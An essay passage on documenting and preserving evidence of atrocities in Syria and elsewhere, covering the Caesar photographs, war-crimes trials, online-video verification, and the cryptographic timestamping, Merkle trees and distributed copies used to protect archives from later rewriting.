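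Such papers let CIJA follow an order through the hierarchy. On 5 August 2011 the committee decided on daily raids against protest organizers and people who damaged Syria's image in foreign media. The heads of the intelligence agencies passed the instructions to their provincial branches. Investigators found a copy in Raqqa on which someone had written "We did that a long time ago." They also needed the reports sent back to Damascus, because an order proves little if nobody carried it out. Superiors are also liable under international law if they know that their subordinates are committing crimes and consistently fail to stop them.

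### The Caesar photographs

Farid al-Mazhan, a military police officer who took the code name "Caesar", helped run a department that photographed the bodies of people who had died in custody. He copied the pictures onto discs and memory sticks and passed them to his sister Khawla and her husband, Ussama Uthman, according to Newsday (2025). He used his rank to get through government checkpoints and his contacts to get through rebel ones. Before leaving Syria, the group uploaded 55 gigabytes of material to a foreign server.

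Assad dismissed the pictures in 2015, saying that anyone could bring photographs and call them torture. Human Rights Watch's *If the Dead Could Speak* (2015) describes how researchers tested them. The collection held 53,275 files, of which 28,707 were pictures of people who had apparently died in custody, showing at least 6,786 bodies. Each body normally had three numbers, for the security branch, the detainee and the medical examination. Defectors and leaked orders helped explain the numbering, and former detainees had seen guards number the dead.

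The researchers matched a courtyard in the pictures with satellite images of a military hospital in Damascus, and a former conscript who had carried bodies there recognized it. For 27 of the dead, they also asked relatives about scars, tattoos and birthmarks, compared the dates of arrest with those of the photographs, and looked for prisoners who had seen the person in detention. These cases were not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate an error rate for the whole collection. But a forger would have had to know about physical marks on people whose families came forward only later.

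There was less technical evidence, because most files had lost their metadata (information such as the date and camera model) during copying, and only 271 still had some. The FBI examined a subset and reportedly found no manipulation. ECCHR's *Systematic torture in Syria* (2017) reports that Caesar's group gave German prosecutors high-definition images, many with metadata, in September 2017. The group apparently had better copies than those it had first shared.

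The photographs contradict the state's medical records. Defectors said doctors attributed deaths to heart or respiratory failure whatever the actual cause, and the three death certificates Human Rights Watch reviewed gave such causes. A doctor working with the Syrian group that held the photographs judged that more than 40 per cent of the bodies were emaciated.

Caesar copied only the photographs he could reach when it seemed fairly safe. The examination numbers suggest that photographers recorded at least 11,000 bodies at two hospitals while he was working there, so his pictures cover about three-fifths of them. Two military intelligence branches account for 82 per cent of the dead in the collection, but they may have killed a different share of the detainees who died in Damascus, because some branches sent their dead to another hospital.

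More than 700 families told the Syrian group that they had recognized a relative. Only one in ten would speak publicly. The others refused because they feared reprisals against themselves or relatives still in Syria.

### Trials in other countries

Syria was not a member of the International Criminal Court, so the court could investigate only if the UN Security Council referred the case. Russia and China vetoed a referral in May 2014. Prosecutors elsewhere then used universal jurisdiction, which lets a national court try certain grave crimes committed abroad.

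A German court in Koblenz tried two former members of Branch 251, a General Intelligence unit in Damascus. Anwar Raslan had been its head of investigations, and Eyad al-Gharib had a minor role. According to CIJA's *Syrian Regime*, the organization supplied 600 documents linked to the branch, some with Raslan's signature, and 13 interviews with former staff. A CIJA director also explained the security services to the judges. The court convicted al-Gharib in February 2021 and Raslan in January 2022, both of crimes against humanity. CIJA has an interest in stressing its own role, but the judges attached "particular importance" to the Crisis Cell documents it had provided, according to the judgment against al-Gharib.

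The trial was also the first in which a court used the Caesar photographs as evidence, according to *Syrian torture trial*. A French journalist who had met Caesar testified about where the pictures came from, according to SJAC's *Inside the Raslan Trial #16*. Markus Rothschild, a forensic expert from Cologne who had examined the bodies in the pictures for the German federal police, found injuries, possible signs of torture or starvation on almost every one, according to SJAC's *Inside the Raslan Trial #17*. The photographs helped to show that torture was systematic across the secret services, but they did not show the 58 people whom the indictment accused Raslan of killing. Witnesses and documents connected Raslan to his own branch.

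In May 2024 a Paris court convicted in their absence three senior Syrian intelligence officials, including Ali Mamlouk, the head of the National Security Bureau. CIJA had given the French authorities 70 documents and 20 interviews with defectors. A month later a Stockholm court acquitted Mohammed Hamo, a former brigadier general accused of aiding unlawful attacks. In June 2025 a Frankfurt court convicted Alaa M., a former military doctor, of killing and torturing detainees.

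The best documents incriminated leaders in Damascus, but most of the people these courts could imprison were lesser officials who had moved to Europe, and Assad fled to Russia.

### Repeated interviews

Documents seldom describe what happened to each prisoner, so prosecutors still need witnesses. The UN's commission of inquiry on Syria interviewed many of them in refugee camps and over Skype, but promised them indefinite confidentiality. Stephen Rapp, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that almost none of this evidence would be available to prosecutors, because trials are public.

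A witness who has spoken to the UN may have to describe the same torture again to a human rights group and then to the police. This is distressing, and a defence lawyer can use small differences between the accounts to question all of them. Defence lawyers can also suggest that witnesses living together in a crowded camp picked up the same story from one another. CIJA tried to avoid both problems by interviewing about 250 victims inside Syria who had never spoken to journalists, human rights groups or the UN.

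Organizations can reduce duplication by sharing evidence they already have. In one Dutch case, CIJA sent investigators 15 interviews and contact details for eight witnesses. But sharing names also creates more lists that could endanger witnesses if leaked.

### The security branches after December 2024

Rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham took Damascus on 8 December 2024, after advancing for less than two weeks. Security officers burned some files before they fled, according to witnesses interviewed for Amnesty International's *Syria*. Beals (2024), in *Preserving evidence and securing justice for Assad's crimes*, reports that fleeing officials also burned server rooms and that former officers ransacked buildings to hide evidence against them.

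People who had no wish to protect the old regime also damaged the records. Some rebels and newly freed prisoners looted and burned documents, and relatives of the missing and journalists took others away, according to Human Rights Watch's *Syria* (2024). More than 130,000 people had disappeared, and families had little reason to trust anyone else to search for them. But the pages they took home are weaker evidence without the rest of their files.

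On 16 December officials promised Human Rights Watch and two other organizations that they would strengthen security at the main sites. By then private groups were already trying to save the surviving records. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre (SJAC, 2025) and a Syrian forensic team preserved and digitized more than 700,000 documents by the end of January. The documents came from sites including Sednaya prison, the Mezzeh military airport and the General Intelligence headquarters, and from the north-east of the country. Rapp urged investigators to protect the originals and store digital copies on servers abroad, according to The National's *Archive of atrocities* (2024).

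In November 2025 Reda al-Jalakhi, the head of the new government's National Commission for the Missing, acknowledged that "a lot of documents were lost" in the first two days. He said the authorities had then quickly taken control of the old prisons and were preserving the remaining evidence. His commission plans a central database for finding the missing. Uthman compared the losses to the new authorities destroying evidence themselves. The fate of the archives of the Baath Party, which had ruled since 1963, was also uncertain, according to the Arab Center Washington DC's *A Blind Spot in Post-Assad Syria*.

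Copies made before the collapse will replace some of the losses. Caesar's network had built a second collection, covering 2014 to 2024, nearly three times the size of the first. ICIJ's *Damascus Dossier* draws on more than 134,000 leaked security files and photographs of more than 10,200 corpses from 2015 to 2024. A UN body that prepares cases on Syria holds a copy of CIJA's archive. These copies matter even under the new government because its leaders include former rebels who may not want every file from the war made public.

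### Testing the Xinjiang Police Files

The Xinjiang Police Files are internal photographs, speeches and directives from the police in two counties of Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where the state has interned large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Adrian Zenz, a German researcher at an anti-communist foundation in Washington, received them from an anonymous hacker and shared them with 14 media organizations, which published them in 2022. Unlike Caesar, whom investigators could interview about where his pictures came from, the hacker could not be questioned in public, so the files' authenticity has to be judged mainly from their contents.

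Zenz began with the identity numbers attached to photographs of detainees. A Chinese identity number encodes a region, a date of birth and the holder's sex, so it should agree with the face and the police record. VOA reports that he compared the numbers with others in the files and with outside sources. Where photographs still had metadata, he checked the dates and camera serial numbers. He also matched the camps with satellite images and public tenders for their construction. The media organizations made their own checks, and the BBC said the images showed real people.

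China's foreign ministry called the files "cobbled-together material" from "anti-China forces smearing Xinjiang", according to DW. That description does not identify any forged page or invented person. At a later press conference, Chinese officials named two people who appear in the files. The Campaign for Uyghurs, an advocacy group, takes this as indirect confirmation that the files are genuine. It is evidence that those two people are real, but it provides little evidence about the other documents.

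Critics have a better argument about how the files were handled. According to the Libertarian Institute's *Credibility and the ‘Xinjiang Police Files’*, metadata in some key documents showed that Zenz and a Uyghur activist had edited them. Translating a document or blacking out a name can leave the same trace, so this does not prove forgery. But readers who have only the edited version cannot rule out other changes. Zenz could have answered the objection more easily by publishing untouched copies where that was safe.

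Zenz told DW that so many such images would be very hard to fake. That argument is weaker now that AI can generate convincing photographs, but a forger would still have to match each face with an identity number, a police record and a building visible in satellite images.

### Preserving online video

Videos of atrocities often appear online first, and investigators may never meet the person who filmed them. The UN human rights office and the law school at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the *Berkeley Protocol*, a manual for using such material. The protocol explains that lawyers usually have to establish the material's authenticity and chain of custody before a court will admit it.

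Suppose someone posts a video of a missile hitting a hospital. An investigator following the protocol would handle it roughly as follows:

1. Save the video itself, along with the web address, the uploader's account name, the description and the time of capture. A screenshot would lose most of this.
2. Calculate a hash, a short value that in practice changes if the file changes at all, and record it immediately.
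3. Record any metadata. Platforms usually strip out the camera's own data, so the investigator may ask the uploader for the original file if contact is safe.
4. Compare the buildings, roads and hills with satellite images to find the location, and use shadows or weather records to check the time. A search for earlier versions can show whether someone has reposted footage from another war.
5. Store the original where nobody can alter it, work on a copy, and log everyone who handles either.

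Fortuna (2025) explains in *Berkeley Protocol* that the log must let an outsider repeat the process and see that nothing has changed. The International Criminal Court's technical rules also call for the source's identity, according to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*. Recording this can endanger the person who filmed, so an archive may have to keep the name in a separate, more secure file.

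Verifying where a video was filmed can prove that a missile hit a hospital, but it does not identify the commander responsible. Lawyers call evidence of the act "crime-based" evidence and evidence that connects the act to a suspect "linkage" evidence. Most videos supply only crime-based evidence, which is why Wiley called them "basically useless" in a criminal case unless other evidence supports them.

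### Evidence that platforms deleted

In June 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find objectionable videos, and it then shut about 180 channels connected with Syria, according to The New Arab's *Assad's crimes may be forgotten*. Software that mainly examines the images may not distinguish a beheading video posted as propaganda from the same video posted as evidence. The Syrian Archive, a group founded in 2014 to preserve such footage, persuaded YouTube to restore about 20 channels with some 400,000 videos. Another 150,000 videos were still waiting for a decision.

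By June 2020, 21 per cent of the nearly 1.75 million YouTube videos in the group's catalogue, or about 370,000, were no longer available online. Almost 12 per cent of its roughly one million tweets had also gone, according to figures from The Economist that Nexa (2020) reproduces. Rudaw reports that the missing share of videos later rose to almost a quarter, even though the group had by then helped to restore more than 650,000.

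These figures include videos that users removed by deleting them or closing their accounts, as well as those removed through moderation. They cover only material that the Syrian Archive had catalogued. Nobody knows how many videos YouTube removed before anyone copied them, and software that blocks a video within seconds of its upload leaves no time to copy it.

Fortuna warns against collecting more material than investigators can manage. That is good advice when the material will remain available, but the Syrian Archive was dealing with videos that could disappear, and it had little choice but to save them in bulk and check them later. Platforms could reduce the need for bulk saving by hiding violent videos from the public while keeping the files and their metadata for courts to request.

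### Who pays for the work

Governments paid for most of CIJA's early work, and by 2015 it was spending eight million dollars a year. Even when organizations like this collect nothing new, they have to pay to maintain servers and evidence rooms for trials that may take place decades later.

In early 2025, weeks after Assad's fall had opened his archives, the United States cut much of its foreign aid. Groups compiling records on Syria's missing lost funding, according to KUOW's *How Trump's cuts to U.S. foreign aid have hobbled Syria's war crimes*. Two forensic teams from the White Helmets, Syria's volunteer rescue organization, depended on an American grant of about $2.5 million, which Washington cancelled and then reinstated, according to Michigan Public's *How Trump's cuts to U.S. foreign aid are imperiling Syria's war crimes* (2025). Even a short interruption is harmful, because rain and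 looters can ruin papers in an unguarded building.

Ukraine had received more of this American money than any other country. Reuters traced over $283 million for investigating war crimes there since 2022 and found that programmes worth at least 40 per cent of it had ended, according to Euromaidan Press' *US funding cuts are stalling investigations into Russian torture and child abductions*. That share includes programmes that expired, so it overstates the direct cuts. The cuts affected the Ukraine Conflict Observatory, which had documented Russia's abduction of Ukrainian children, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Trump wants to slash war crimes investigation funds, Reuters reports*. Kravchenko's *The US aid cuts jeopardize investigation into Russian war crimes in Ukraine* reports that Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian group that has documented Russian war crimes since 2014, laid off staff and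 suspended an archive project.

The US State Department says it still supports such work but wants Europe and other partners to pay more, according to UNITED24 Media's *War crimes experts halt trips to Ukraine due to Trump administration funding*. Kravchenko writes that almost all of the more than 40 organizations investigating war crimes in Ukraine have been short of money, so other donors have evidently not filled the gap.

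## Timestamps, hashes and distributed copies

An investigator who saves a video and records its hash can later show that the file has not changed, but only if a court believes the hash is as old as the investigator says. Someone who controls both the file and the log of hashes can alter the file, calculate a new hash and enter it under the old date. Timestamping prevents this by putting the hash in a dated record that the file's holder cannot change. A timestamp cannot restore a lost file, however, so archives also need copies in several places.

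### What a hash does

SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same value.

Hashes work as evidence because nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. Such files exist, since there are more possible files than hashes, but someone trying files at random would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to match a given SHA-256 hash.

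Nobody can feasibly reconstruct a file from its hash, so a witness can publish the hash of a secret document without revealing its contents. This protection fails if the contents are easy to guess. If a file contains only a date of birth, anyone can hash the roughly 36,500 dates in the past century and see which one matches.

### Linking timestamps together

Haber and Stornetta, two researchers at Bellcore, an American telecommunications laboratory, worked out how to date digital files without trusting the service that dates them. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) begins with a service that keeps a dated copy of every document it receives. Clients have to show this service their confidential documents, and it has to store them all. Clients can avoid both problems by sending only a hash. The service then adds the time, signs the result with a private key and returns it as a certificate.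 Anyone can check the certificate with the matching public key, but a dishonest service can still sign a false date.

Their solution was to link each certificate to the one before it. Certificate 500 contains the client's hash, the time, and details copied from certificate 499, including that client's hash. Certificate 500 also contains a hash of the linking details in certificate 499, which depend on certificate 498, and so on back to the start. After handling the next request, the service tells client 500 who client 501 is.

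Suppose a ministry writes a false arrest report in June and bribes the service to date it 4 March. The clients who came next on 4 March already hold their certificates, and none of those certificates contains the report's hash. A suspicious judge can ask one of these clients for a certificate and see that the hash is missing. The service also cannot give a document a future date, because the certificate would have to contain hashes that other clients have not yet sent.

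Haber and Stornetta acknowledged that the service could still prepare a whole chain of false certificates, with enough accomplices that a judge would give up checking before exposing it. Mike Just, in *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures*, later demonstrated a collusion attack on the scheme and warned that a protocol can fail even when its algorithms are secure. The risk of collusion is greater under a dictatorship, where every client of the service may be a government office. The service can reduce this risk by regularly publishing a value from the chain where many outsiders will keep it. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, suggested newspaper advertisements, which libraries keep on microfilm.

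The 1991 paper also describes a scheme with no central service. The document's hash determines which *k* members of a large group have to sign and date it, so a forger cannot choose witnesses who would lie. If a fraction *ε* of the members would lie, the forger has to try about (1/*ε*)ᵏ documents before finding one whose witnesses would all lie. With half the members dishonest and 50 witnesses, that is about 10¹⁵ attempts. Even if 90 per cent were dishonest, 330 witnesses would give the same protection. But the calculation assumes that a ruler cannot fill the group with invented members.

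### A Merkle tree for eight documents

If a trustworthy certificate appears only once in every million documents, a judge may have to check up to a million links in the chain. A Merkle tree shortens this work by combining hashes in pairs until only one value, the root, remains.

```
                      root
               /               \
          h1234                 h5678
         /     \               /     \
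      h12       h34         h56       h78
     /   \     /   \       /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4     h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Here h3 is the hash of document 3, h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 joined together, and so on. The archive publishes only the root. To prove that document 3 was among the eight, its holder produces the document and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. A judge then does the following:

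1. Hash document 3 to get h3.
2. Combine h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Combine h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Combine h1234 with h5678 and compare the result with the published root.

The judge does not need to see the other seven documents. If someone has changed "4 May" to "7 May" in document 3, h3, h34, h1234 and the root all differ from the originals, and the last step fails. To hide the change, a forger would have to find another file or pair of hashes that gives one of the original values, which is infeasible.

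Each level of the tree has half as many values as the level below it, and the proof needs one hash from each level under the root. A proof for one of *n* documents therefore needs log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up, which is 3 for eight documents, 20 for a million and 30 for a billion. With SHA-256, 30 hashes take up less than a kilobyte.

### Checking that a log only grows

A court that logs its judgments in a Merkle tree publishes a new root whenever it adds judgments. Readers then need to check that the new log contains everything in the old one. Suppose the log held judgments 1 to 6 on Monday and holds 1 to 8 on Friday. Monday's root was the hash of h1234, which covers judgments 1 to 4, and h56, which covers 5 and 6. The court supplies these two hashes and h78, which covers the new judgments. A reader combines h1234 with h56 to get Monday's root, then combines h56 with h78, and h1234 with the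 result, to get Friday's. If both match the published roots, the first six judgments have not changed.

If the court had removed or edited an earlier judgment, it could not find hashes that produced both the old root and the new one. Chinese courts could not have quietly removed thousands of judgments from such a log, although they could still have blocked access to the texts. The proof stays short as the log grows. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the technical specification for one such log, gives a maximum of log₂ *n* + 1 hashes, rounded up, for a log with *n* entries.

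A dishonest operator can get round this check by keeping two logs and showing journalists the one that contains an embarrassing judgment and everyone else the one that omits it. Each log grows correctly, so each group's checks succeed. The groups can discover the deception only by comparing roots, which is another reason to publish the root in a newspaper or another place where everyone sees the same value. Laurie and colleagues concede that their specification does not solve this problem, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

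### Systems in use and whom they require people to trust

Certificate Transparency logs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. A company that issues certificates may give one to an impostor by mistake or under government pressure. The website's real owner can monitor the log and notice a certificate that nobody at the site requested, although the log does not prevent the certificate from being issued. Users have to trust the log's operator not to show different versions to different people, and someone has to monitor the log. The specification describes the method as suitable for any kind of data, so governments could use it for judgments or decrees.

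OpenTimestamps, a free service, stores its Merkle roots in the shared public ledger kept by users of Bitcoin, a digital currency. Each block in the ledger contains a hash of the previous one, and adding a block takes a lot of computing. To change an old block, someone would have to redo that work for it and every later block. Peter Todd, the Bitcoin developer who wrote the software, explains that its servers combine all the hashes they receive in a second into a Merkle tree. They later place a root covering many such batches in a single Bitcoin transaction. A presentation at SFSCON (2025), a software conference, put the number of companies using OpenTimestamps in the dozens.

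Users do not have to trust the operators of OpenTimestamps servers to be honest, because the operators cannot forge a Bitcoin block. But users need a server to stay online until they have downloaded the complete proof, which takes a few hours to become available. They also have to trust that no single group controls most of Bitcoin's computing power. According to Todd, the date in a block is very likely accurate to within two or three hours. That is accurate enough for most archives, but not to show which of two orders issued on the same morning came first.

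For more than a decade, some Estonian registries, including health records, have used a hash-linked timestamping system from the company Guardtime, which combines hashes in trees and periodically publishes a summary value in newspapers. An official who secretly deleted someone from such a registry could not change the values already printed, so the deletion could be detected. People still have to trust officials to enter correct information. Restoring a deleted entry requires a backup, because the hash shows only that something has changed.

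The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for "content credentials". A camera or editing program hashes an image, lists any changes it made, such as cropping, and signs the hash and the list with a private key. Viewers have to trust the manufacturer, the issuer of its certificate and the photographer, who could have photographed an AI-generated picture on a screen. Anyone can also strip the credentials from a file, so a file without them could be authentic or fake.

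### How libraries repair one another's copies

LOCKSS, short for "Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe", began as a way for libraries to keep journals that publishers had moved online. Each library collects its own copy from the publisher's website. About every three months, according to *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System*, the library's computer asks a random sample of other libraries to hash their copies. The request includes a new random value that they must hash with the text, so they cannot reuse an old answer. If the library's copy disagrees with, for example, 80 per cent of the answers, the computer replaces it with a copy from one of the libraries that disagreed. If the answers are inconclusive, the computer alerts the staff.

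A library therefore trusts the consensus of the others but never any single one. In *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* (2003), Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues simulated an attacker who instantly took over a third of the computers and then kept attacking for decades. In the worst case, the attack raised the chance that a reader would see a damaged copy by a further 3.5 per cent. The design also avoids long-lived secret keys, because they tend to leak.

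American libraries have used the system for federal documents since 2008, according to LOCKSS's *Happy 16th Birthday to the USDocs PLN!*. They wanted a collection independent of federal control, and 36 libraries have taken part at various times, according to slides published by FDLP, the federal depository library programme. The collection includes the *Federal Register*, which publishes government regulations. If the government edits a regulation on its own website, the libraries' earlier copies will still show the original wording.

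Voting can also spread a false text. An attacker has to change the vast majority of copies within a short time, which is hard for a hacker but may be easy for a government that can order every library to make the change. Any libraries that kept the true text would then lose the vote, and their computers would replace it with the false one. Checking each copy against a hash timestamped before the change would reveal it. *Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems* recommends using both voting and hashes.

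### How many copies are enough

If each of *n* copies has a probability *p* of being lost, and the losses are independent, the probability of losing them all is *p*ⁿ. Suppose five libraries each have a 10 per cent chance of losing a file over the next 20 years. The chance that all five lose it is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

Now suppose all five are in the same country, and there is also a 5 per cent chance that its government will order them to destroy the file. If *q* is the probability of such an order, the chance of losing every copy is:

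*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ⁿ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00001 ≈ 5 per cent

That is about 5,000 times the earlier figure, and another hundred copies in the same country would not bring it below 5 per cent. Moving two of the five copies to a second country would cut the risk to about 0.3 per cent, if that country's government is equally likely to order their destruction but decides independently.

Copies on the same host can be lost together, just as copies under the same government can. In late September 2025, a fire at a data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, affected 647 government systems and destroyed 96 of them, according to Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire*. One of the destroyed systems was G-Drive, where 125,000 officials kept 858 terabytes of work files. The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* reports that the government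 judged the data hard to recover because there was no backup. If five agencies had each saved a copy of a report on G-Drive, the fire would have destroyed all five.

In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, Baker, Shah and colleagues calculated the chance of losing a file stored on two disks, using figures for disks sold around 2005. If nobody checks the disks for silent errors, the chance of loss within 50 years is 79 per cent. Checking three times a year reduces it to 0.8 per cent, but it rises to 7.8 per cent if one disk's failure cuts the other's expected time to failure to a tenth. The researchers think real failures may be even more closely connected. For example, one administrator with access to every copy can delete them all by mistake.

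These figures cover accidents, and a ruler is likely to go after the remaining copies once he knows where they are. An archive planning for a hostile government therefore has to ask who can give orders to each holder, who owns the building and who has the administrator's password. If two copies share an answer, they should count as little more than one.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain time, even if every word in it is false. Soviet officers could have timestamped the documents they forged for the Katyn graves, and the timestamps would have been valid. A forger who plans ahead can also prepare two contradictory versions of a record, timestamp both, and later produce whichever is useful.

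The best defence is to timestamp everything before anyone knows what will matter. Haber and Stornetta suggest that an organization hash each day's documents into a log and timestamp the log that evening. If officials later realize that a document is incriminating, they can't change it without detection, and the log will also show if someone destroys it. But the log cannot reveal a document that nobody entered. South Africa's Security Branch apparently passed on its order to destroy files by word of mouth, so there would have been no written order to hash.

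When a file is lost and only its hash survives, nobody can reconstruct the contents, but the hash can still confirm a copy that turns up later in a private collection. The copy has to be identical to the lost file. If someone has converted it to another format or rescanned the page, the hashes will not match, even though every word is the same.

Someone who steals a ministry's private key can sign forged decrees and put any date on them, which casts doubt on the genuine ones too. Bayer and colleagues showed that timestamping a document together with its signature solves this for older records, because only the ministry could have made a signature timestamped before the theft.

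Hash functions also become less secure as computers get faster and mathematicians find weaknesses. A broken function casts doubt on every timestamp that relied on it, so archives have to renew their timestamps with a stronger function before that happens. They have to timestamp the document and its old certificate together. The 1991 paper proposed timestamping only the certificate, a mistake its authors acknowledged a year later. The certificate contains only the old hash, so a forger who could break the old function could make a false document to match it. Because renewal requires the documents themselves, archives need to keep the files, and the staff and money to process them, for as long as the evidence may be needed.

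A partly broken hash function may still be good enough for dating files. Researchers can now make two files with the same SHA-1 hash, but they have to create both at once, and nobody has shown how to match the hash of an existing file. Todd argues in *How OpenTimestamps 'Carbon Dated' (almost) The Entire Internet With One Bitcoin Transaction* that SHA-1 timestamps therefore remain valid. He is right about dates, but an official who prepared two versions of a record in advance could later replace one with the other without invalidating the timestamp.

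A government can also ban the tools by blocking the servers, refusing to accept the proofs in its courts, or punishing people for having the software. A ban would be hard to enforce completely, because a hash is short enough to read over the telephone to a friend abroad, who can then timestamp it. But using a hash can be dangerous. Someone who publishes the hash of a banned document under their own name reveals that they probably had the document, and police can search a confiscated computer for a file that matches the hash.

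### Records that nobody timestamped in time

If nobody timestamped a record before AI could forge it convincingly, a timestamp made today shows only that the record existed today. It is still worth making because it protects the record against later rewriting, which language models have made easy. Future doubts can then concern only what happened before the timestamp.

Some older files have a timestamp that their holders may not know about. In 2017, years before AI could produce convincing forgeries of most documents, Todd and others timestamped about 750 million files in the Internet Archive with one Bitcoin transaction. They used hashes that the Archive already published. The project missed some files, and it covered saved web pages only in large bundles, many of which the public cannot download to check.

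The proofs then became hard to obtain. In an undated exchange on Mastodon, a user called verpcr pointed out that the page hosting them had been down for more than five years. The root is still in Bitcoin's ledger, but checking a file also requires the hashes that link the file to the root. Anyone who downloaded the database in time can still supply them. Todd replied that the Internet Archive had made no progress on timestamping its own collection, and that he understood some people there wanted nothing to do with Bitcoin.

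An undated forum post, *timestamping through the Singularity*, proposes timestamping large libraries now, in case a future AI system rewrites the historical record. Its author timestamped the index files for pirate collections of about 90 million scientific articles and 7 million books. The index files contain hashes of the texts, so timestamping them also dates the texts without processing each one again. One commenter objected that an AI able to rewrite every physical record could rewrite the ledger too. Another thought that people who found old documents contradicting everything they believed would dismiss the documents as a hoax. The second objection also applies to an ordinary government whose official history is widely believed.

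For most older records, the best evidence of date is a copy that someone else obtained long ago. If a foreign library bought a microfilm of a newspaper in 1985, the film and the library's purchase records help to date the text without any cryptography. Archivists can find such copies, have each holder hash its own, and timestamp the hashes before any of the copies disappear. This does not help with an entry in a state database that nobody outside the government ever copied. Only the government can vouch for that entry's date, and a timestamp made now cannot show whether someone changed the entry last year.

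## Whether control of records makes rule permanent

Timestamps and foreign copies can protect a record only after someone has made it. A ruler who stops people from making records, and controls the ones that exist, could leave his opponents with almost no evidence. The argument that this would make his rule permanent is that, without shared evidence, opponents cannot show that abuses happened, agree on a common grievance, identify who was responsible, or restore what officials took. Fewer people would therefore demand a reversal, and those who did would lack the means to carry it out.

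Showing that abuse occurred and agreeing on a grievance help people bring a ruler down. Identifying culprits and restoring losses mostly happen after he falls, and missing records hinder this later work far more than they hinder his removal.

### Testing each step

Records matter for convincing strangers; someone the police have beaten already knows it happened. Losing records therefore does most to hide abuses that few people witnessed and quantities, such as economic growth, that nobody can observe directly.

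Opponents with different complaints can also march against the same ruler. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), a study of why revolutions take people by surprise, lists the usual explanations for the 1979 overthrow of the Shah of Iran: hatred of the Shah, corruption, the brutality of his secret police, his apparent disdain for the country's Islamic heritage, and economic imbalances. Iranians could resent any of these without access to records. A published statistic can still help opponents, because everyone sees the same number and knows that others have seen it, so suppressing it may delay a protest.

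The argument is strongest when it concerns identifying who was responsible. Romanians knew who ruled them without any documents, but judges in Koblenz needed signed papers and witnesses to connect Anwar Raslan with the crimes of his intelligence branch. Losing such papers protects commanders and officials whose names the public never knew. Even a well-meaning government may be unable to restore property or citizenship if the only record of it is gone.

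Good records do not guarantee accountability either. In *Why transitional justice fails without collapsing*, Fraiese writes that courts and legal bodies in Guatemala and Tunisia still exist, but political actors have gradually turned them to other purposes from within.

### The dictator's information problem

Control of records also has a drawback for the ruler. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe argued that frightened subjects hide their opinions, so a ruler learns less about discontent as he becomes more powerful, and has more reason to be afraid. In his theory, dictators divide their resources between repressing opponents and rewarding loyal followers. A ruler who cannot tell these groups apart will waste money on both repression and rewards. Egorov and Sonin (2024) likewise consider gathering information very important for governing efficiently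 and staying in power, even though dictators also censor news and spread propaganda. Mao's government, for example, exported rice based on fabricated harvest figures.

The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu is the standard example. In 1968 tens of thousands of people cheered him in Bucharest's Palace Square when he condemned the invasion of Czechoslovakia. In December 1989 party officials hastily assembled another crowd there for him to address. He was visibly shocked when it jeered, and he was dead within four days.

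Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, tested Wintrobe's reasoning with a mathematical model. A ruler is popular with probability *p*, but neither he nor the opposition knows whether he is. If he is popular, the public shows support. If he is unpopular, people pretend to support him with probability *q*, which rises with repression. After seeing support, both sides therefore put the chance that he is popular at:

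*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

The ruler can mobilize his security forces, which costs him something but guarantees his survival. If he does not, the opposition decides whether to challenge him, and it wins only if he is unpopular. Suppose *p* is 0.4 and a challenge is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 0.3. These illustrative figures give three outcomes:

| Repression | *q* | Chance he is popular after a show of support | What happens |
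|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.87 | The opposition believes the support is real and does not challenge him |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.57 | If mobilizing would cost half the value of power, he gambles on being popular, and falls 43 per cent of the time |
| High | 0.9 | 0.43 | Mobilizing is cheap, so he does it every time and survives |

In this model, ignorance is most dangerous to moderately repressive rulers. Very repressive rulers survive by paying for protection they may not need. The result is purely theoretical, but it weakens the claim that rulers who destroy their own sources of information will necessarily fall.

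Gehlbach and colleagues also show that elections with some real competition can make the ruler safer. When he wins, the opposition stays quiet, even though he sometimes wins by fraud. This works only if the result still contains some information, so a ruler who falsifies every result gives up a way to persuade his opponents that they would lose.

### Hidden preferences

Kuran's theory explains how a government can collapse even though almost everyone appears to support it. People gain rewards or avoid punishment by publicly supporting the stronger side, but they also dislike pretending. Those who privately oppose the government switch sides once they expect the opposition to be large enough, and those who dislike the government most switch first.

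Suppose each of ten people will protest once a certain number of others are protesting, and their thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. One person protests and nobody joins. If a minor incident lowers one threshold from 2 to 1, that person joins, then the person whose threshold is still 2, and so on until all ten are protesting. Nine of the ten have the same opinions as before. An honest opinion poll taken the previous day might have found widespread discontent without revealing how close the protest was.

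Kuran supports this with examples of well-informed people who failed to foresee revolutions. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, the CIA considered his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April. Early in 1917, Lenin predicted in Switzerland that people his age would die before revolution came to Russia. Other theories could also explain why these revolutions came as a surprise, but the examples make it hard to infer from apparent calm that a regime is permanent.

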